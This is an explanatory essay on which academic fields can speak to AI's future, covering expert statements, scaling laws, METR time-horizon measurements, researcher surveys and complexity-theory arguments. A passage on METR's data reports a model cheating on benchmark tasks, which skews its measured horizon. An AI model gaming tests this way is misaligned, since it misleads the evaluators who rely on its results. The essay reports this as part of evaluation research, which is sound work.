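# Which disciplines hold relevant expertise on the future of AI

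## What the question is and who claims to answer it

Researchers in many fields make predictions about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Computer scientists measure what AI systems can do and project the trend. Economists estimate how machines affect output and wages, historians compare AI with earlier inventions, and philosophers examine arguments about how a machine more capable than people would behave. Their conclusions often conflict, so a government or a reader of the news first has to work out which kinds of knowledge are relevant to which part of the subject.

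On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a signed one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported more than 350 signers. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center described a "historic coalition of AI experts" joined by philosophers, economists, climate scientists and nuclear scientists.

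Thirteen days later the Secretary-General of the United Nations passed the warning on. António Guterres (2023) said in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* that the alarm was loudest among the developers who had designed the technology. "These scientists and experts have called on the world to act," he said, asking his audience to take them seriously. He did not name the statement, but his comparison with nuclear war points to it. He also warned that the new systems must not distract from the damage that online hate and lies were already doing.

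Experts were divided. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point out that Guterres presented one side of two disputes as a single scientific assessment. The more visible dispute is over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual work, would be a threat or a blessing. The other is over whether AI is on course to transform society at all, which they regard as a disagreement about how technology has changed societies in the past. They note that Hinton himself attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

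The disagreement did not follow disciplinary lines either. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, but he did not sign the statement, as the German broadcaster DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar, who work at Bengio's own institute in Montreal, argued against the focus on extinction in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. The Science Media Centre, which supplies British journalists with comments from scientists, collected ten responses in its *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics, saw no existential threat "or any evidence for one". Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of information technology, argued that if no one can prove that superintelligent machines with internet access could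 not kill everyone, prudence requires treating them as a threat. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI, complained that the signers had not described how extinction would happen and said it was up to them to do so. Tony Cohn, who works in the same field, thought AGI was not imminent but wanted planning to start at once because international agreements take so long. These four men have similar training, but each was answering a slightly different question.

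Some of the dispute was about priorities rather than AI. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) challenged the word "priority". They argued that if the signers believed existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the signers should be shutting down their data centres. If the signers believed the danger depended on some unforeseeable scientific advance, the harms already under way should come first. This argument leaves out the case Cohn had in mind, a danger some years off that takes years to prepare for. Whichever side is right, skill in building AI systems does not settle how to rank a present harm against a possible later one.

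### A chain of linked questions

"The future of AI" covers at least five questions, and answering one does not answer the others. What will the systems be able to do? How widely will people and firms use them? How will that use affect the economy? How will governments respond? Will the result be catastrophic?

An engineer can establish that a supermarket's self-checkout machine scans goods and takes payment correctly, but not how many shops will buy it, which depends on its price, on theft and on customers' patience. Someone who counted every machine in the country would still not know how many cashiers had lost their jobs, because a shop may move its cashiers to stocking shelves or stay open longer. An economist who knew the exact job losses could not deduce from them whether the town council would restrict the machines, or whether anything worse than annoyance would follow.

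Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, draw a similar distinction for AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). They distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it reaches widely used products; and it has measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the last. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

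The links need not come in order. A system that helps an attacker break into computer networks or design a pathogen could do serious harm before many people use it, so the first question can bear directly on the last. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that capable systems will speed up their own adoption, which would shorten the delays that earlier technologies faced.

### What the systems are and where they stand

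Most current AI systems have at their core a large language model, a statistical model that developers train on very large amounts of text, and often images or sound, to generate new text. Before training, the model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers with arbitrary values. A training program feeds it a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The program then adjusts each number slightly to make the piece that actually comes next more probable. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of text. Developers then train the model further on answers that people have rated, and on mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check, to strengthen the patterns behind good answers. Programmers don't write the resulting abilities into the model. Developers discover many of them by testing the finished model,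 so even they have to forecast what the next one will do.

An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions. A developer turns a language model into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out its output. Suppose the goal is to fix a bug in a program. The model generates a command to open a file, the software runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input, and the model generates the next command. This repeats until the program passes its tests or the attempt fails.

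AGI is harder to define, because forecasters use the term for several things. Some mean a system that can do most economically valuable work. Others compare AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability. By that method, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. The related term "transformative AI" refers to effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whatever the system's abilities. The choice of target can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

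Progress has been fast. In 2023 Cohn considered language models' inability to construct complex plans reliably a more serious defect than their invented facts. In December 2025 the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. As of December 2026 the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take such a person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Language models drafted most of the RAND study, although the researchers had to remove references to papers that did not exist.

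### Boundary work and kinds of expertise

People argue about which field a subject this valuable belongs to. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, introduced the term boundary work for how scientists describe science to place rivals outside it. The term now covers any effort to establish that a question belongs to one field and not another. Gieryn's main case is John Tyndall, who lectured on science in Victorian London and wanted public money for it. Tyndall stressed that science dealt in empirical, useful facts when he argued against the clergy, who called national days of prayer to end cattle plague and cholera. He stressed its abstract theory when he argued against engineers, whose steam engines many Britons credited to workshop skill alone. Gieryn expected such arguments wherever a profession wants to expand into another's territory, shut out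 rivals within its own, or escape control and blame. He thought disciplines within science would also use them against one another.

The signers' page of the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* sorts names into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". Amodei is in the first group. Altman is in the second, with the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Christine Parthemore, who directs a centre on strategic weapons. The statement compares AI with nuclear war, but the page doesn't separate Parthemore, a specialist in such weapons, from the other notable figures.

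Critics of the statement drew boundaries as well. The law professor Ryan Calo, writing in the magazine Undark, argued that talk of extinction raises the status of the people closest to AI and costs companies less than repairing the harms their products already cause. He also dismissed "speculative philosophers". Calo granted that most signers were sincere, and Gieryn likewise held that Tyndall was not acting in bad faith, because science really is both practical and theoretical. Since a claim can serve its maker's interests and still be true, detecting boundary work is only a reason to look for independent evidence.

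Two other sociologists drew a distinction that is more useful for judging the claims themselves. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) asked why anyone should value scientists' advice if scientists have no special access to truth. They answered that scientists have relevant experience, which can give people different kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is enough skill to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is enough understanding to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. Collins acquired interactional expertise by studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. He can discuss their experiments but cannot perform them.

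Formal qualifications matter little on this account. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster dropped radioactive fallout on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, local sheep farmers knew things about grazing and rainwater that government scientists did not. The farmers had contributory expertise without certificates, but the scientists did not learn enough about the farmers' world to use it. According to Collins and Evans, only one side needed to learn enough about the other's world. They also hold that scientists have no more technical authority outside their specialism than any other citizen.

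Suppose a machine learning researcher predicts mass unemployment within five years. Her contributory expertise in training models is relevant to the first link of the chain. But her prediction also depends on how quickly firms reorganise, what happens to prices and wages, and what new work people find. She has no special standing on these questions unless she has spent enough time with labour economists to follow their disputes. If she says that only those who build the technology understand what is coming, she is doing boundary work of the expanding kind.

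An economist who predicts that language models will never manage long projects is in the opposite position. He knows how firms adopt machines, but he probably knows the models through news reports, summaries and his own use of them. Collins and Evans observe that people who learn about a scientific dispute secondhand tend to be more certain than those inside it, because summaries leave out the doubts. His confidence about capabilities may have the same cause. If he replies that jobs are a matter for economists, he is right, but that doesn't support his forecast about models. The two could still produce a better forecast together than apart if one of them learns to discuss the other's field.

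Collins and Evans use the distinction to rank people within a field, and admit that they have almost nothing to say about which fields are relevant. The distinction is also of limited use for the future, because nobody has contributory expertise in systems that do not yet exist. *Against Conflating Expertise*, an internet forum post, compared AI developers to a mechanic in Gutenberg's day, who could repair a printing press but was poorly placed to foresee what printing would do to Europe. A reader asked for other inventions whose effects outsiders had predicted better than the inventors. The writer named the internet and nuclear weapons, but the reader was not persuaded, and only a comparison of the two groups' past predictions could settle the disagreement.

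### Which fields speak to which question

| Question | Fields that address it | What they start from |
|---|---|---|
| What will AI systems be able to do? | Computer science, biology and neuroscience, cognitive and social science, robotics | Test results and mathematical limits; brains and evolution; human learning and culture; machines at work in the physical world |
| How widely will people use them? | History of technology, economics | The spread of earlier inventions; the costs and habits of firms |
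| What will that do to the economy? | Economics, history of technology | Models of tasks, wages and growth; past industrial change |
| How will states respond? | International relations | Rivalry, alliances and the sources of military power |
| Will the result be catastrophic? | Philosophy, computer science, international relations | Arguments about the goals of advanced AI; observed behaviour of current systems; the history of arms races and war |

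Two groups do not fit into a single row. Scholars in science and technology studies, the field of Gieryn, Collins and Evans, ask who chose these questions and who benefits from the choice. Forecasters put probabilities on events anywhere along the chain, and some of them, the superforecasters, have a proven record of accuracy on shorter-term questions, mostly about geopolitics. In one tournament, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured argument.

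## Computer scientists: measured trends and mathematical limits

Computer scientists address the first link in the chain, what AI systems will be able to do, in two very different ways. Machine learning researchers measure existing systems, fit a curve to the results and extend it. Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem requires, and some researchers have used the field's tools to argue that machines cannot learn to behave like people in any practical amount of time. Their proof seems to rule out the fast progress that the curves suggest.

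### Scaling laws

A language model's training program measures its errors with a number called the loss. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, so better prediction means a lower loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained models of many sizes and found that the loss falls along a power law:

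L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

Here N is the number of adjustable values in the model, N_c is a constant and α is about 0.076. Similar laws held for the amounts of training text and computation. For computation the exponent is about 0.05, so a tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or roughly 0.89. Each 11 percent reduction in loss therefore takes ten times as much computation as the one before.

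Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind fitted a fuller formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the amount of training text, and A and B are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict language perfectly. Kaplan's team had found a trend that held over an enormous range, but it led them to advise developers, wrongly, to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. Hoffmann's team concluded that model and text should grow in equal proportion, and tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion adjustable numbers. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation, because Chinchilla had trained on more than four times as much text.

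OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had used scaling laws to forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But loss does not directly measure what a model can do. OpenAI could also forecast GPT-4's success rate on part of a programming test, but other abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The laws also cover only the first stage of training, in which models learn from text. Many recent gains in programming and mathematics came from a later stage, in which models practise on problems whose answers can be checked.

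### Time horizons

Forecasters wanted a measure of AI ability in human terms. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR has since extended the measurements.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task. Finally it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

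P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon, h, is the value of t at which the predicted success rate is one half. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter time at which the predicted rate is 0.8. Both horizons measure human time, and agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest.

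In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks:

| System | Released | 50% horizon, in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

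The horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. The older set of tasks gave 165 and 109 days for the two shorter periods, so the estimated speed depends partly on which tasks METR chose.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside test of the method, treated the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that makes every task look twice as long would double every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then underestimate how long those tasks take.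 ErnestScribbler had no data to test for this bias.

The units are another problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best systems crossed the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the acceleration in those years may come from the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has even units as degrees Celsius do, and that whether progress is "exponential" depends on what one plots. Lewis is correct, but a forecaster who only wants to know when an agent will manage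 a day's programming does not need even units.

The most serious limitation now is METR's shortage of hard tasks. Of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more in the January set, it had timed people on only five. METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. Cheating by models makes the estimates even less reliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours in June 2026 if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

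### A worked example: reaching eight hours

Suppose a forecaster in April 2026 wants to know when agents will complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success. The best horizon at that success rate is then about 1.5 hours, so it must double about 2.4 times (log₂(8/1.5)). That would take about 10 months, until February 2027, if the horizon doubles every four months, or about 17 months, until September 2027, if it doubles every seven.

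It's unclear from recent history which doubling time to use. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original 80 percent horizon for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 25 minutes. Growth from 25 to 90 minutes in eight months means a doubling every 4.3 months. However, METR later used a larger set of tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's 50 percent horizon by 55 percent. If the 80 percent horizon rose in the same proportion, to about 39 minutes, the doubling time was closer to 6.6 months.

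Progress was then apparently faster than either assumption. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a reconstruction for 1 September 2026 that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges many benchmarks, into METR-style horizons. It puts the 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours, whereas even a four-month doubling would have produced only about 3.3 hours by then. By this estimate, agents passed eight hours during the summer. Naam cites the figure in order to argue against it. It is a conversion rather than a measurement, and it falls in the range where METR has the fewest tasks.

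People who relied on the trend have mostly underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50 percent horizon at the end of the year. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that seven weeks later METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66, and that her forecast already looked much too conservative. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, made a similar correction. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, two of the group's members shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

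The past rate might stop being a guide at all if AI systems speed up AI research, because that would change the process that generates the curve. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates in response to this one estimate, despite its wide range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they forecast that AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. METR (2026), in its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, found a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers but considered it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

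### What AI researchers expect

Forecasters can also ask the people who build the systems. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled 67 computer scientists in 1972. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of an eventual machine takeover called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. At a 2006 conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41 percent of 123 participants said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years.

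Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, put a more careful question to four groups in 2012 and 2013, asking when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people they asked, 170 replied, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2040. The groups differed less than one might expect, with a median of 2040 among participants in a conference on general AI and 2050 among the field's 100 most cited authors. But only 29 of those 100 replied, and the survey's organisers had also organised two of the conferences whose participants they surveyed.

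The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025). In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, about 15 percent of those they had invited. The survey produced the median dates of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the automation of all labour. Sarma and colleagues explain the 69-year gap partly by the time deployment takes. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The same experts therefore gave incompatible answers to almost the same question, depending on whether it was worded in terms of tasks or occupations.

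The form of the question also matters. Respondents who gave a probability for a fixed year produced later dates than those who named the year in which the probability would reach 50 percent. According to Sarma and colleagues, such framing can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a one in ten chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before, and ChatGPT was released between the two. A group with a stable model of where its field was going would not have changed its estimate so much in response to one product, so the survey may reflect researchers' surprise more than their foresight.

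In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main learned society, published the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of the 475 respondents to its survey, most of them academics, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question gave no date and did not define "current approaches", so the result is weak evidence that experts expect progress to stall, though commentators often quote it that way. A researcher who expected one further invention to produce AGI by 2032 should have answered "unlikely". Since then developers have combined larger models with more training on problems whose answers can be checked, and with software that lets many agents work together. Respondents could reasonably disagree about whether this is scaling or a new approach.

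Neither survey reflects the agents of 2026. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026, the 2023 survey was the most recent large one they could find.

### Benchmarks and real work

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, usually with answers that software can score. METR itself gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work. The people it times are new to the task, as a contractor would be, whereas an employee knows the project and the colleagues. The tasks come mainly from software and related fields, and they have complete instructions and results that a program can judge. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

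Company data suggest that AI's time horizons are much shorter on internal work than on benchmarks. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. That puts the 50 percent horizon on OpenAI's own work at no more than a few hours, when the best models had already passed METR's 16-hour limit. The gap is wider at 80 percent success. Naam calculates that the benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which makes the internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. On the benchmark measure, models therefore passed the worked example's eight-hour mark several months ago, but on the internal estimates they are still more than five doublings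 away from it.

The ratio exaggerates the gap in skill, though, because an 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to a task's length. If a fifth of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible, badly described or dependent on files the agent cannot open, no agent will reach 80 percent at any length, and its horizon will fall towards zero however capable it is. Naam himself discusses the objection about impossible tasks. In OpenAI's figures, success rates varied by type of work, from 79 percent at monitoring training runs to 25 percent at writing code that serves models to users. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that gains on benchmarks do not carry over.

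Independent tests suggest that models are weakest at judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's first results with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of these tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, although the newest models had risen in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index.

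Even a perfect forecast of benchmarks would not be enough to predict AI's effects on society, which also depend on prices, laws and habits. Epoch AI examined forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40 percent and the best actual score was 40.7. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software faults, they expected 88 percent and the result was 81. Their forecasts about society were much less accurate. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. Because they underestimated AI's commercial success and overestimated public concern,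 no single correction for optimism or caution would have fixed both forecasts.

### An argument that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive and computer scientists, ignored such trends. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* they argued that engineers cannot produce human-like AI by training systems on data, whatever the method and however good the data, because the search for the right program would take too long. They do not deny that thinking may be a form of computation or that a machine could in principle think.

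Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows as a fixed power of the input size, such as n². They call it intractable if every method takes time that grows faster than any such power, as 2^n does. For an input of size 100, n² is 10,000 and 2^n is about 10^30. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, as when checking a school timetable for clashes. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nearly all theorists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, though nobody has proved it.

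The argument has five steps.

1. Human behaviour is a distribution D over pairs of situations and responses. An imaginary engineer may draw as many samples from D as she can use, without errors, and may apply any learning method.
2. Her goal is modest. She must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that responds in a human-like way noticeably more often than chance.
3. Now consider a different problem. Someone supplies samples and promises that either some short program fits their source perfectly or no short program fits it better than chance. The task is to say which. Building on a result by the theorist Shuichi Hirahara, van Rooij and colleagues show that this is NP-hard, even for methods that may use random choices.
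4. A fast method for the engineer's goal would also solve this other problem. Run it on the samples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beats chance, a perfect fit exists. If it does not, none does.
5. So a fast way of learning human-like behaviour would give a fast way of solving every problem in NP. If that is impossible, learning human-like behaviour is intractable.

Intractability matters because the number of possible situations grows so quickly. If each word in a 900-word conversation could be only one of two, there would be 2^900 possible conversations, or about 10^271. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system companies build in the near future will be at best a "decoy" that resembles human thinking without reproducing it.

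Michael Guerzhoy (2024), a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He traced the error to an assumption about D. Step 3 establishes that no fast method works for *every* distribution, but an engineer only needs one that works for human behaviour. To prove their claim, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard distributions. Guerzhoy thinks this would be difficult because they would need to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in tendencies that make some patterns much easier than others for particular learning systems to find.

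The reply is convincing because the proof uses no facts about people. If "human behaviour" were replaced with "the labels people give to photographs of cats", the same five steps would show that software cannot learn to recognise cats, which it has done for more than a decade. Behaviour in open-ended situations is far more varied than labels on photographs, and nobody has proved that software can learn it, but the theorem does not settle whether it can.

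### What the general theorems do imply

The confusion over D is an example of a common one. Most hardness results concern the worst case. They show that any fast method fails on at least some inputs. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training a neural network of only three units is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard. Engineers now train networks with billions of adjustable numbers, but this doesn't refute the proof. They accept good settings, while the theorem is about finding perfect ones, and their data come from the world rather than from an adversary who picks the hardest examples.

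The "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, states that any two learning methods perform equally well on unseen cases, on average over all possible relations between inputs and outputs. Suppose a learner has seen the sequence 0, 1, 0 and must predict the next digit. If every sequence is equally likely, the next digit is 1 half the time, so the rule "continue the pattern" is no better than a coin toss. The theorem rules out a learner that succeeds without assumptions. But most of the relations in Wolpert's average are pure noise, so the theorem gives no reason to expect failure in a world where patterns tend to continue.

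Some limits still apply to particular systems. If a code is secure, no machine, however intelligent, can learn to read it from examples without the key. If no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, even a superintelligent system will have to rely on approximations and on finding cases that happen to be easier. These limits constrain what advanced AI could do, but they apply to people too, so they do not prevent AI from reaching human ability.

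### The test of mathematics

Mathematics is a good test for both kinds of reasoning. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Fourteen months later AI solved a problem that had defeated professionals for generations. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether their solutions always remain smooth. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

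The credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof of blow-up without any outside force, as Terence Tao (November 2026) described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. That month mathematicians using AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers.

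These results are a limited success for the extrapolators. A proof is the ideal checkable product, and progress was fastest where their measurements had shown it to be fast. But the time horizon could not have predicted the event, because no human had solved the problem and so there was no human completion time to use. It is also unclear how to score 10,000 agents working for 88 hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent. METR does not count a job as long if many workers could do its parts separately.

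The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues still holds, because it concerns imitating people from samples of their behaviour. A model trained on checkable problems learns from a different signal, and nobody judges a proof by whether a person would have written it. Van Rooij and colleagues could also maintain that such a system is a poor model of human thought, which was their main concern. The practical forecast that many readers drew from the theorem holds up much less well. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is itself NP-complete. Yet people and machines both find long proofs of interesting theorems, which they could not do if worst-case difficulty determined what is possible in practice.

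Theorists have revised their views of AI as new results appeared. In September 2024 Tao, a leading mathematician, compared working with OpenAI's o1 to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. In 2008 Scott Aaronson, who works on quantum computing and complexity at the University of Texas at Austin, answered Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* with a blog post titled *The Singularity Is Far*. By 2022 he had taken leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In *The QMA Singularity* (2025) he reported that GPT-5 had supplied a key step in one of his own proofs, a formula for tracking how close a quantity comes to its maximum. He said he would have called the idea clever if it had come from a student. When he tried similar problems on the models available a year earlier, the results were much poorer.

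Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that using AI in such work had become standard by November 2026. He was discussing a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who had found a method for computing the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. The method takes time proportional to the network's size and makes no random choices, and theorists had sought one like it for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them. In another post that month, Aaronson mentioned an AI-assisted result on quantum proofs that he had almost forgotten within days, though it would have been among the best of 2025.

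## Biologists and neuroscientists: what brains and evolution show about intelligence

The brain is evidence that a physical system can have human abilities, and complexity theory does not rule out machines that have them. An adult brain runs on about 20 watts and develops its abilities within a few decades. Forecasters have used such facts to estimate how much computation AGI would need. Some biologists have gone further and drawn conclusions about what machines cannot do or whether they would ever seek power.

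### The brain as a yardstick

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough for any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists.

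His main method was to count signals. A neuron, or nerve cell, fires brief electrical pulses that reach other neurons through connections called synapses. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), gives the figures:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 pulses per second = 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second

10^13 to 10^15 signals per second × 1 to 100 operations per signal = 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second

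The second line is weaker because nobody can yet reliably measure how a neuron in a living animal turns its inputs into outputs. One very detailed model of a neuron would put the total near 10^21. Carlsmith also tried scaling up from the retina, whose function engineers can partly reproduce, and got estimates from 10^12 to 10^20. He concluded that 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and that there was a less than 10 percent chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He warned that his choice of experts may have favoured low figures. He also compared his method to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough but not the minimum needed.

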